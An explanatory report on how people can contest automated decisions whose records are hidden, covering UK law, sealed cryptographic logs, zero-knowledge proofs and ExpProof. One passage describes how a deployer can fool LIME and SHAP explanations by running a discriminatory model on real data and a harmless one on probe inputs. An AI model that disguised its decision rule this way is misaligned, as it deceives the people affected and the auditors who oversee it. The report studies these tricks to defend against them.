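# Contesting automated decisions when the decision records are hidden from the people affected

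## What contesting an automated decision requires, and why records are hidden

An automated decision is a decision that software makes, wholly or in large part, about a person (the affected person), such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit, cover a hospital stay or close an account. Organisations that make automated decisions commonly keep a decision record for each case, which can include the inputs, the model version, the output, the time and any human review. Some keep these records in a form that an auditor or a regulator can check but the affected person cannot read.

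Such secrecy often protects legitimate interests, but it also makes decisions harder to challenge. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) use "contestability" to mean the ability to challenge a decision effectively. They list three things that can limit it, among others: too little information about the system, technical opacity, and weaknesses in the right to contest.

### Explanation, contest and recourse

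Suppose an employer's screening software rejects a job application. The applicant may want an explanation, which is the employer's account of why the software rejected her. She may want recourse, which means changing her own circumstances to get a better result next time. Or she may want to contest the rejection, which means arguing that it was wrong to get it reversed.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contest, which aims at a past one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, add that the person's beliefs also differ. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly and tries to become someone who would repay. An applicant who contests the decision maintains that she would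 have repaid the loan. The person and the organisation can therefore cooperate over recourse, but a contest makes them adversaries, and the organisation may have reasons not to help the person find the error.

Different information is useful for recourse and for contesting a decision. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have produced a different decision, for example that the lender would have approved the loan had the applicant earned $5,000 more. This is useful for recourse. Huang and Grote argue that for contesting a decision, the useful counterfactuals tend to concern things that the applicant cannot change and the lender is not allowed to use, such as race or age. Many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, so a lender can truthfully send the one about income without revealing whether one about race is also true.

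*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She then knows why she lost, but she has no way to find out whether the score was correct.

### What a contest needs

A workable contest needs notice, reasons, evidence, a forum, a standard and a remedy. The list follows Stewart's account of five ways contests fail, with notice added.

Contesting an automated decision first requires notice, because people cannot challenge a decision they have not heard of. In the United States, constitutional due process requires notice for a wide range of government decisions, and *Challenging the Machine*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, stresses that the Supreme Court has insisted on notice that people can understand. People next need the reasons for the decision. Most existing law on automated decisions concentrates on these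 reasons, although how much explanation the law guarantees is disputed.

People need evidence to test the reasons they are given. Huang and Grote imagine a first-time buyer, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her ratio of debt to income is too high. The bank may have made a clerical error, used the wrong formula or relied on old data. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it mentioned the ratio and gave a threshold that Aisha knew she already met. Showing her the figures on file would be simpler and more reliable. Freiesleben and colleagues give three grounds for reversing a decision: a wrong input whose correction would change the result, relevant facts that the model never considered, and disagreement about the person among equally well-supported models. An affected person will struggle to establish a wrong input or disagreement among models from an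 explanation alone. Stewart wants the law to give people evidence access, the ability to see inputs and outputs, compare cases or test the system.

The remaining requirements are institutional: a forum, a standard, and a remedy. A platform that tells a user when it removed a post but offers no appeal leaves the user with evidence and nowhere to present it. If an appeal body has unlimited discretion, there is no standard against which anyone could prove a case. Huang and Grote distinguish the standard for triggering a review, which is a serious possibility of error, from the higher standard for overturning the decision. Confusing the two harms the affected person, who can often meet the lower standard but could meet the higher one only with documents that the other side holds. Stewart illustrates the lack of a remedy with a credit bureau that admits an error but leaves the record unchanged.

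Article 22C of the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires organisations to give people information about significant automated decisions and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these rules date from 5 February 2026. They cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they don't apply to a system that only advises a human.

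The article does not specify the evidence, standard or remedy for contesting a decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, addresses some of this in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). A person refused a loan might need to know what data the lender processed, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The human reviewer must have real authority to change the decision, and the organisation has one month to act on a request, or three in complex cases. The ICO also advises organisations to give the reviewer all the relevant data that the system used, but does not advise giving it to the affected person, who gets an explanation.

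### Why organisations hide records, and who still sees them

One reason records are hidden is to protect other people's privacy. A refused applicant can show unequal treatment most directly by finding a very similar person whom the lender accepted, but that means looking at a stranger's finances. Freiesleben and colleagues briefly note this problem and use artificial comparison cases instead. Letting people query the model carries a related risk. Huang and Grote warn that someone who gets enough answers can reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. The organisation's own staff can see the real comparison cases, and a data protection regulator can demand them. Privacy is a poor reason for withholding the applicant's own data from her, though a record that mixes her data with other people's may need editing first.

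Records are also hidden to protect trade secrets. A company that sells a scoring model loses its advantage if rivals learn how the model works, and the law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret. Courts decide who may see this material. A judge may inspect it alone (in camera review) or release it to the other side's lawyers and experts under a protective order, which restricts what they may do with it. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, point out that a protective order can limit what lawyers may tell their own clients. The affected person may therefore never read the record, even if their lawyers get access to it.

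Claims of secrecy can also be unfounded. Bamberger and colleagues recount how New York City's medical examiner used the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program for analysing mixed DNA samples, in criminal cases from 2011. The office called the program proprietary and refused to give defence lawyers the source code, or even to give their experts a working copy to test. In 2016, after courts had relied on the program for five years, a federal judge found that the office had no legitimate proprietary interest in withholding the code and ordered the office to hand it over under a protective order.

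The last reason is to prevent gaming. People who know the rule can arrange their affairs to pass it without having the quality it is meant to detect. Tax authorities keep their audit criteria quiet for this reason. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO acknowledges a similar risk with recruitment software, where too much information could help candidates game the system.

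The argument for hiding records is strongest in fraud control. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. The department paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024/25. In its public entry on the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withholds 17 items, including the model's architecture, datasets and version number, under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers law enforcement. A human caseworker decides every flagged request, and claimants can appeal in the ordinary way. But to guard against bias, DWP does not tell caseworkers that the model made the referral, so they cannot tell a claimant whether software flagged her request.

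Some outsiders have been allowed to see more, under conditions. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, investigated whether the model treats nationality as a sign of risk. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA reports that officials showed it classified information which satisfied it that the model does not. It could publish only a general reference to the assurances. This is some evidence about the model, but it doesn't help a claimant whose own file contains a mistake, because the IMA was not examining that file.

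It is also hard to tell when fear of gaming justifies secrecy. In *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, Public Law Project, a legal charity, criticised the department for withholding a fairness analysis of the same model on the ground that it could help fraudsters. The department did publish a fairness assessment in July 2025. Bamberger and colleagues observe that judges in the criminal courts generally defer to security claims about algorithms, so there are few cases in which disclosure could have revealed a flaw.

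### Four ways to check what one cannot see

Cryptographers and chip makers offer ways to check a claim about data or a model without seeing the data or the model. These methods, known as privacy-preserving verification, avoid having to choose between showing a record and hiding it.

The simplest ingredient is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from any data, from a single number to a whole archive. The same data always give the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards, or to find two inputs with the same hash. An outsider who receives a file's hash in January and the file itself in June can hash the file and compare the two hashes to see whether anyone altered it in between.

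A plain hash hides little when there are few possible inputs. If a file contains only a salary below 100,000, anyone can hash every whole number up to 100,000 and look for the match. The usual solution is to include a secret key or a random string in the calculation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that whoever holds the key can repeat the calculation and confirm that the data have not changed. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that the board still considers a keyed hash personal data.

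A commitment is a short code that fixes a value while keeping it hidden. According to the EDPB, a properly made commitment prevents the owner from changing the value later and reveals nothing about it to an onlooker. A common method is to hash the value together with a long random string and publish the result. The owner opens the commitment by revealing the value and the string, and anyone can then redo the hash to check that the value is the one fixed earlier. This check would not detect that the owner had committed to a false value.

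A zero-knowledge proof goes further because the secret never has to be revealed. It proves cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Bamberger and colleagues adapt a story about a man who claims he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. His friend secretly pulls off a handful and asks how many she is holding. If his claim is true, he can count the needles on the tree again, subtract and answer correctly. She becomes convinced of his ability without learning how many needles the tree has. If she takes a random number between 1 and 100, a bluffer has a one in a hundred chance of guessing right, and a one in a million chance of doing so three times in a row.

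Real proofs use mathematics instead of needles but keep the same three properties. The checker accepts a true statement, rejects a false one except with negligible probability, and learns nothing else. Such a proof can show that a committed model, given committed inputs, produced a stated output. Bamberger and colleagues credit Joshua Kroll and co-authors with proposing this in 2017 as a way to verify procedural regularity, meaning that every case was decided by the same rule, fixed in advance. The proof shows that the organisation followed its rule, but not whether the rule was sensible or the inputs were correct.

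A secure hardware enclave relies on a chip, while the other tools rely on mathematics. The ICO's *Privacy enhancing technologies* (2023) calls it a trusted execution environment and describes a sealed area of a processor whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. Through remote attestation, the chip issues a signed statement of what code the enclave has loaded, and an outsider can check the signature before sending the enclave any secrets. The enclave works on unencrypted data, so it avoids the heavy computation that some cryptographic methods require. But the outsider must trust the manufacturer, whose keys back the signature and whose design has to withstand attack. Researchers have found ways to infer an enclave's secrets from its timing and memory use.

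### A lender and a misplaced zero

A small invented case will serve for comparing these tools with one another and with legal remedies. A lender scores each applicant by a single formula:

score = 700 − 10 × (debt in thousands)

Suppose a lender scores applicants by subtracting one hundredth of their debt from 700, and approves anyone who scores 600 or more. One applicant owes 1,800, but her decision record gives the debt as 18,000. She scores 700 − 180 = 520, and the lender refuses her. With the correct debt, she would have scored 700 − 18 = 682 and been approved.

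### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Where figures on contests exist, they usually give an overturn rate, which is the share of contested decisions that are reversed. This rate covers only the decisions people appealed, and people do not choose at random whether to appeal, so a rate of 60% does not show that the organisation gets 60% of all its decisions wrong.

Let *e* be the share of all refusals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *b* the share of rightly refused people who appeal. If reviewers never make a mistake,

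overturn rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

This equals *e* only when *a* and *b* are the same, that is, when wronged people are no likelier to appeal than anyone else.

Suppose two benefit offices each refuse 10,000 claims. The first wrongly refuses 500 people and lets all claimants see their files. Half of those 500 appeal, along with 2% of the other 9,500, which makes 250 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. Careful reviewers overturn 57% of the refusals appealed. The second office wrongly refuses 3,000 people and keeps all files hidden. Its claimants cannot tell whether they were wrongly refused, so only 2% of each group appeals, which makes 60 justified appeals and 140 unjustified ones. Its reviewers see only the same misleading record the software used, so they catch half of the errors appealed and overturn 15% of the refusals appealed. The second office makes six times as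 many mistakes as the first, but its overturn rate is about a quarter as high.

Stewart's own collection of 168 legal cases over algorithmic decisions shows the same selection effect. Challengers succeeded in 102 of the 120 cases that had reached an outcome (85%), but Stewart warns that the sample reflects which disputes reach litigation. It mostly leaves out people with weak claims and people with strong claims but no lawyer.

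An overturn rate still provides some information. The ICO tells organisations that frequent reversals on review may point to a fault in the system. If the reversals are correct, there were at least as many wrong decisions as reversals, so the first office made at least 250. To estimate the error rate itself, someone must re-examine a random sample of all decisions, including undisputed ones, using the full records.

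## Sealed decision logs that auditors can check and affected people cannot read

An organisation that keeps a sealed decision log publishes commitments to its records, or hashes of them, so that it cannot change the records later without detection, but it keeps the contents private. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) explained in *Accountable Algorithms* how an organisation could use such a log to show that it had applied the same rule to everyone. By 2026 engineers were drafting standard formats for similar logs.

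### Proving that someone followed a secret rule

Kroll and his co-authors, computer scientists and lawyers, aim for procedural regularity. They want the organisation to commit to its rule before it knows whose cases it will decide. Anyone with the rule and the inputs should be able to reproduce each result, and no interested party should control any random numbers the rule needs.

Suppose that in January the lender with the misplaced zero publishes a commitment to its scoring formula and its pass mark of 600. In March it refuses the applicant and publishes commitments to her recorded debt and to the outcome. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the January formula, applied to the March debt figure, gives the March outcome. An auditor can use the proof to confirm that the lender followed its formula without seeing the formula or the debt. If a court later orders disclosure, the lender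 opens the commitments, and the court can be sure that nobody has since replaced a discriminatory formula with a neutral one.

Kroll and colleagues compare a cryptographic commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, using an example from the board game Diplomacy. Players write down their moves in secret and hand them to a game master, who reveals them all at once. The envelope stops a player from changing a move after seeing the others, but a player can still write an impossible move, so the game master has to check for that. In the cryptographic version, a zero-knowledge proof replaces the game master's check.

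Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the code, a simpler remedy, is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is unnecessary because the proof establishes procedural regularity while the code stays secret. It is insufficient partly because few people can read source code, and even experts often cannot predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learned but not the rule it arrived at. If the system updates itself after every case, the published version is out of date before anyone has studied it.

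The best argument for sealed logs is that publishing a rule does not show that anyone used it. A taxpayer selected for an audit could read the whole selection program and still wonder whether an official had singled her out. Random selection makes this worse, because an official can rerun a draw thousands of times in a few minutes and keep the result he prefers. The published code would be consistent with whichever draw he kept, so better code or more expert readers would not help.

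That argument concerns whether the organisation followed its rule. A person who thinks the rule itself is bad needs to see it or test it, and Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. They say the same tools can establish some facts about a rule's content, for example that a credit formula does not use race. Such a formula can still discriminate, which they treat as a separate problem.

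They are also wary of relying on individuals to audit decisions about themselves. Most people are poorly equipped to do it, and someone who sees only her own file cannot discover that the organisation favoured others or that its rule discriminates. These concerns are a good reason to have auditors as well, but they do little to justify keeping the applicant from seeing her own debt figure. The article itself notes that a transparent rule is no substitute for reviewing particular decisions.

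Bamberger and colleagues later called the underlying problem a verification dilemma, which means having to choose between proving a fact and keeping sensitive information private. A borrower exposes her finances to qualify for a loan, a company reveals a trade secret to win a lawsuit, and a regulator that publishes its detection software makes the software easier to evade. Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the dilemma when a computer can check the disputed fact from committed data. They can show that a lender applied its formula to the figures on file, but not that an applicant owes 18,000, because that depends on facts outside the lender's files. ExpProof, a proof that an explanation came from a secret model, has the same limit.

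### From SCITT to Internet-Drafts

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a way to make signed statements public and hard to retract. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. The architecture is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. A company signs a statement, for example about a piece of software, and sends it to a transparency service. The service adds the statement to a log that only grows, and returns a receipt proving that the statement is in the log.

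If a company signs every log entry and then deletes the embarrassing ones, the remaining signatures are still valid. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) describes two proofs that address this problem in append-only logs. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that today's log extends last month's with nothing removed or changed. A dishonest log operator could still rebuild the entire log with different contents, so Kamimura recommends regularly depositing the log's current hash with outsiders.

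RFC 9943, which concerns supply chains, has been through the IETF's standards process, but the proposals to record AI decisions in a similar way have not. They are individual Internet-Drafts, working papers that expire after six months. The IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress, and it has endorsed none of those discussed here. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) has "Standards Track" on its title page, but this label indicates the author's intention.

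Reilly proposes a register of an organisation's AI systems, whose entries a SCITT service could hold. A second draft by Kamimura covers refusals by AI systems. Both use hashes but no zero-knowledge proofs, so they can establish what an organisation recorded and when, but not that a system followed a secret rule.

### One sealed field, step by step

In Reilly's register, the organisation commits to each field of a record separately. It draws a salt, a random string of at least 128 bits that it never uses again, and computes

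c = H(name, salt, value)

where H is a hash function, by default one called SHA-256. It publishes *c* and keeps the salt and the value, which together are the opening material. The field's name goes into the hash so that nobody can pass off the opening of one field as the opening of another.

The salt prevents guessing because 128 random bits give each possible value about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes. It also prevents the person described by a value from checking it. Suppose the lender seals the applicant's debt in this way. She knows she owes 1,800, but without the salt she cannot hash that figure and compare it with the published hash, so she cannot tell whether the lender recorded 1,800 or 18,000.

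A Merkle tree then combines the commitments into one short code. Take a decision record with four fields in alphabetical order: debt, model version, outcome and score. Leaving out some formatting, the lender computes

left = H(c_debt, c_model)

right = H(c_outcome, c_score)

root = H(left, right)

Changing a single digit in any field changes the root. To reveal only the debt field, the lender sends the field's name, its salt and the value 18,000, along with the codes *c_model* and *right*. The recipient recomputes *c_debt*, combines it with *c_model* to get *left*, and combines that with *right* to get the root. If the result matches the published root, 18,000 is the figure the lender sealed. The recipient learns nothing about the score. Larger trees need only slightly longer proofs, about ten codes for 1,000 fields.

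Reilly calls this package a selective disclosure response. It names the recipient and carries the organisation's signature, so a leaked copy can be traced to that recipient. The recipient must also confirm that the root belongs to a record in the register, because the package alone proves only that someone signed a value.

In the worked example in Reilly's draft, a company's AI assistant sorts customer support tickets. A business customer asks where the company processes its data. The company opens two fields, for regions and subcontractors, in a disclosure that expires after ninety days. The customer learns nothing about how long the company keeps data or how it evaluated the system.

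### Who can open the register

Reilly defines a "relying party" as anyone who uses evidence from the register, and gives as examples an auditor, a regulator, a customer checking a supplier, a data protection officer and a company that builds on the system. The definition is broad enough to include people whose data the system processes, but they are not among the examples and have a separate label, "data subject". Nothing in the draft entitles them to an opening.

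Opening a sealed record would also do little for the refused applicant, because the register has no entry for her refusal. It lists systems and what happens to them, such as revisions, evaluations and incidents. Reilly excludes logs of individual decisions. Reilly also bars model inputs and outputs from the records, even as commitments, because a commitment can be used to confirm a guess about the value it hides. An incident record must give the kind and scale of harm without identifying anyone harmed. The lender's four-field decision record therefore uses Reilly's mathematics but breaks the draft's privacy rules.

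The applicant could still use the public fields, which give the system's purpose, model version and degree of human oversight. If the lender registered the system as fully autonomous in January, it could not easily claim in June that a person had made the decision. In the UK, the right to contest covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, so the registry entry could determine whether she has that right. A public incident entry saying that the system had misread debts might also prompt her to ask about her own file.

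The register covers only the systems that the organisation entered. Reilly asks organisations for a regular signed statement of what their register covers and how they searched for missing systems. An organisation that only asked its departments to declare their systems can say so and still comply.

### What erasure does to a later dispute

Privacy law can require an organisation to erase personal data, which is difficult if the data are in a log that nobody may edit. In Reilly's scheme, the organisation deletes every copy it controls of the value and the salt, including backups, and adds an entry stating which fields it erased, when and on what basis. The commitment stays in the log, so auditors can still verify the rest of the log, but nobody can open the commitment without the deleted value and salt.

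Destroying the opening to a sealed log entry (the data needed to verify its contents) could make a dispute over that entry impossible to resolve. Suppose the lender destroys the opening to the applicant's debt field after a year, and she complains in the fourteenth month. The log still proves that the lender sealed a debt figure on the day of the refusal and has not altered it, but not whether that figure was 1,800 or 18,000. Neither she nor the lender can use the log to prove the figure, so the result may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

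She would be in a much better position if she had already received the opening. She could check it against the commitment, which still exists, and prove the 18,000 figure even after the lender had erased its own copy. Reilly lists the fact that recipients keep what they have received as a limit of erasure, but it protects people contesting decisions. Online age checks that delete the evidence they used raise the same difficulty.

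Reilly also warns that no jurisdiction has settled whether leaving a commitment in place after deleting the data satisfies a legal duty to erase, and advises organisations to keep fields likely to hold personal data out of the register. The EDPB's view that a keyed hash is still personal data supports this advice. Organisations that follow it will leave out the fields that an affected person would most want to see.

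### One outcome for every attempt

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes logging individual decisions, but only those about whether an AI system produces or refuses the text, image or other content that a user asks for. Kamimura was responding to an incident in January 2026 in which, by Kamimura's account, the chatbot Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working. Outsiders could not check whether the system had refused anything.

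Under the draft, the system logs an attempt as soon as a request arrives, before any safety check. It later logs an outcome, which is a denial, a generation or an error. Each attempt must have exactly one outcome, so that

attempts = denials + generations + errors

If a log shows 1,000 attempts, 40 denials, 950 generations and 7 errors, at least three attempts have no recorded outcome. The system may still be working on them, or the logging may be incomplete. An auditor also has to match outcomes to attempts by identifier, since an attempt with two outcomes could offset one with none in the totals.

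The rule does not catch every omission. If the provider deletes both an attempt and its outcome, the sum still balances, and the auditor needs a commitment to the whole set of entries to detect the deletion. If the provider never logged a request, the auditor has no record of it to find. In the October 2026 version, Kamimura dropped the claim that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging and instead described what it makes detectable.

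The log must contain a hash of the prompt (the user's request) and must not contain the prompt itself. This keeps the log from becoming a collection of harmful material, but it also means that nobody can judge from the log alone whether a refusal was right. A user who kept her exact wording could hash it and show that it matches the logged attempt, if she is allowed to query the log. She would not need a key from the provider, because the draft does not call for a salt. For the same reason, an outsider could test a list of likely prompts against the log. Kamimura suggests access controls, query limits and short retention as defences, all of which would also hinder the user.

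When an entry records a denial, the risk category, risk score, written reason and note of any human involvement are all optional. Kamimura says the entry establishes that the provider claimed a refusal, and when, but not that the refusal was correct. Kamimura knows of no implementation of the format by anyone outside the organisation behind the draft, and reports that no regulator, court or auditor has accepted such entries as evidence.

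### What the affected person gains

Sealed logs do address the real problem of record tampering. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Reilly would require organisations to send the register's latest hash to an outside timestamping service at least once a day. The lender would then have about a day to rewrite an entry undetected. It could not backdate a new formula or claim in June that its March pass mark had been different.

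The sealed log helps the applicant mainly when someone opens it. If she sues and the court orders disclosure, she can trust that the file has not changed since March. Without a court order or a regulator's investigation, she gains little unless the lender acts differently because it knows that others may check.

The misplaced zero would pass every test because the mistake happened before the record was sealed. The lender used its January formula, it has not altered the inputs since March, and 700 − 180 is 520. An unfair formula would also pass. If the lender took off points for living in a poor district, a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that it did so consistently. Reilly concedes that a register cannot detect a determined liar, though it can show when the lie was recorded and who told it.

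An auditor could look for bad inputs by comparing a sample of files with outside sources. But if the auditor samples 100 of 10,000 refusals, any one applicant's file has a 1% chance of being checked.

A sealed log could even weaken her position. Reilly thinks the most likely failure in practice is that people will assume a system is well governed because its register is verified, and advises software makers not to display words such as "compliant" or "safe". A reviewer hearing an appeal could make the same mistake and treat the 18,000 as established because the lender's record is "verified".

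### Giving the person her own openings

The lender could give the applicant the openings to her own record. She would see the 18,000, recognise the mistake and be able to prove that the lender had relied on it. Since every field has its own salt, this would reveal nothing about anyone else's record.

For a clerical error, an ordinary copy of the figures might work just as well, and Huang and Grote recommend providing one. The opening adds proof that the copy matches what the lender recorded at the time. That proof matters if the lender has since corrected its database or the two sides do not trust each other.

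Neither Reilly's draft nor Kamimura's refusal draft gives affected people a way to check their own records against the log. A format that did would need an entry for each decision, without a public commitment about each person. It could publish a single Merkle root per day. A lender that decides 10,000 applications a day could then give each applicant a path of at most 14 hashes linking her record to that day's root. The format would also have to entitle her to the opening, which is the data needed to check her record against its commitment. The opening should arrive with the decision, because one that she has to request months later may no longer exist.

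An applicant's own data would have to be in separate fields from trade secrets and other people's data, so that the lender could open her fields without opening the others. In Reilly's design, each record lists the names of all its fields, so an applicant who is shown three of ten fields can see that seven remain sealed and ask why. Lenders may object that the names reveal what data their models use.

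The format would need a ban on destroying openings while a contest is pending or still possible, and a way to attach the contest's result to the original entry. Reilly's register already handles corrections by adding a new record that supersedes the old one without deleting it.

Even with all this, the applicant would have shown only that an input was wrong. She would also have to show that correcting it changes the result, but the formula is still secret. Using the method of Kroll and colleagues, the lender could prove in zero knowledge that its January formula approves someone with a debt of 1,800. The lender would have to limit such requests, because an applicant who could ask about 5,000, then 15,000, then 9,000 and so on would soon discover that the cut-off is 10,000.

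### What a record has to preserve

Opening a sealed field is useful only if the field contains something informative. Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, work it out again (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by asking what a reader could no longer do if the record left each question unanswered. The table applies the questions to the entries for a refused request in Kamimura's format.

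| Question | Needed for a challenge? | Answer in the refusal entries |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Yes | Optional risk category |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | Optional risk score at most |
| On what material did the decision rest? | Yes | Hash of the prompt |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | The AI system; human involvement optional |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | Yes | Optional policy identifier and reason |
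| What status resulted, where and for how long? | Yes | Refusal, with its time |
| What does the status not establish? | No | None |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | Yes | None |
| Can a reader work the decision out again? | No | None, and the log omits the prompt |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Yes | None |

The required fields record which system issued a refusal and when, which is enough information to count refusals but not to contest one. Providers may add their own fields to make the record fuller.

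Brandes also separates four questions that people often confuse: whether a record has the right form, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether it is true, and whether the decision was right. Generic software checks can settle only the first. Two invented records illustrate this, as both pass all of Brandes's automatic checks. In one, someone rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement, and a reader could discover this only from a log that the decision-maker did not write. The other is a truthful record of a wrong decision. A system flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule for changes made after enrolment began, although the dates in the record put the change earlier. Anyone who applies the rule to those dates will find the error.

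The misplaced zero is closer to the clinical trial case. The record accurately shows that the lender relied on a debt of 18,000, but that figure was wrong, and so was the decision. The correct figure is not in the record, and the applicant is the person most likely to know it. An auditor could rerun the formula on the complete file without noticing the error.

A record can also follow the required format and contain almost no information. Brandes had earlier written a standard format for decision records, and found that its validation accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 online platforms in the European Union's public database of content restrictions. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty",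 in the required field for the facts it relied on.

The sample is small, a language model did the coding before Brandes checked it, and users receive a separate and possibly fuller statement. The result still matters for sealed logs, because a commitment to the word "VIDE" verifies as well as one to a full account of the facts, and an auditor who checks the commitments without opening any fields would pass both.

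## ExpProof, a proof that an explanation was computed from a secret model

Even if a lender keeps a sealed log, a refused applicant usually sees only an explanation, and she has to trust that it describes the model that refused her. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose that the lender attach a zero-knowledge proof to each explanation. By verifying the proof, the applicant can confirm, without seeing the model, that the lender computed the explanation by an agreed method from the model it had committed to.

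### How a lender can fake an explanation

A lender with a secret model can refuse people with one model and explain the refusals with another that looks fairer. It can also use a different model for particular applicants, or change models after an audit. A proof of procedural regularity covers only the decision, so it would not expose a false explanation. Even a lender that uses one model can give misleading explanations, because many explanation methods use random numbers and adjustable settings. The lender can pick the settings that make a discriminatory refusal look harmless.

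Bordt and co-authors described the underlying problem in 2022. A bank that refuses a loan would prefer to give an explanation that nobody can contest, because an accurate one could help the applicant prove discrimination in court. They concluded that explanations generated after the fact are "highly problematic in an adversarial context".

Slack and co-authors had already demonstrated one such manipulation in 2020 against LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain a decision by running the model on altered copies of the person's data. These copies often don't resemble real people's data, so software can learn to recognise them. The researchers applied a discriminatory model to real people and a harmless one to the altered copies, so the explanations described the harmless model. In 2021 they showed that counterfactual explanations can be manipulated too.

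An applicant normally can't catch a dishonest lender by checking whether its explanations are consistent with one another, because that requires many decisions with their explanations and the applicant has only one of each. Yadav and colleagues also object that such checks leave the whole burden of proof on the customer.

### How LIME explains a decision

ExpProof uses LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. A complicated model often behaves almost like a simple linear formula for people who closely resemble one another, and LIME relies on this.

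Let *x* be the applicant's data and *f* the model. LIME makes small random changes to *x* to create *n* artificial neighbours, *z*₁ to *zₙ*, and runs the model on each. It gives each neighbour a weight that shrinks with its distance from the applicant:

πᵢ = exp(−‖x − zᵢ‖² / σ²)

The setting σ controls how quickly the weight falls. LIME then looks for the coefficients *w* that make this sum as small as possible:

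Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

The squared term measures how badly the linear formula reproduces the model's outputs. The last term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which penalises large ones and pushes unimportant ones to exactly zero. Statisticians call this kind of fit a lasso. The explanation is the *K* largest coefficients and the features they belong to.

For the applicant whose recorded debt is 18,000, LIME might create three neighbours who owe 17,000, 18,000 and 19,000. The lender's formula gives them 530, 520 and 510 points. With equal weights and a constant term, the best-fitting straight line would fall by 10 points per thousand of debt. The penalty reduces this to 9.75, so LIME reports that debt lowers her score by 9.75 points per thousand, close to the true figure of 10.

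If the lender explains its yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores, LIME has no difference to explain, because the lender refuses everyone who owes more than 10,000 and all three neighbours get the same result. Yadav and colleagues address this with a variant called BorderLIME. It moves away from the applicant in several random directions, in steps of fixed length, until the decision changes, and runs LIME at the nearest point where that happens. For this applicant, BorderLIME would explain the decision at a debt of about 10,000. That explanation is more informative, but it describes a borrower who owes little more than half of what her record shows.

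### What the lender has to prove

Before it sees any applications, the lender publishes commitments to its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and to a secret random number. The model's structure, such as its number of layers, is public. The settings for LIME can be public or committed.

The applicant then sends her data and a random number of her own. The lender adds her number to its own and feeds the sum into the hash function Poseidon, whose outputs determine the artificial neighbours. Because the lender fixed its number before it saw hers, it cannot keep drawing neighbours until it gets a convenient explanation. The proof shows that the lender derived the neighbours correctly.

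The weights πᵢ are harder to handle because they involve an exponential, and the proof software works with whole numbers and simple arithmetic. The lender takes the exponentials from a precomputed table and proves that each value it used appears there. A second table converts evenly spread random numbers into ones that follow a bell curve.

The lender next needs proofs of inference, which show that a committed model produced a stated output from a stated input. It needs one for the applicant's own decision and one for each neighbour, so with 300 neighbours it has to prove 301 runs of the model.

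The lender must also show that the coefficients are the right ones. Solving the lasso inside the proof would take a lot of computation, so the lender solves it outside and proves only that the answer is good enough. Each possible set of coefficients gives a value for the sum LIME tries to minimise. In the example with three neighbours, a slope of −9.75 gives 9.875. A related calculation, the dual problem, gives lower bounds that hold for every set of coefficients. The lender supplies one such bound and proves that the duality gap, the difference between the sum for its own coefficients and the bound, is no more than a small agreed margin.

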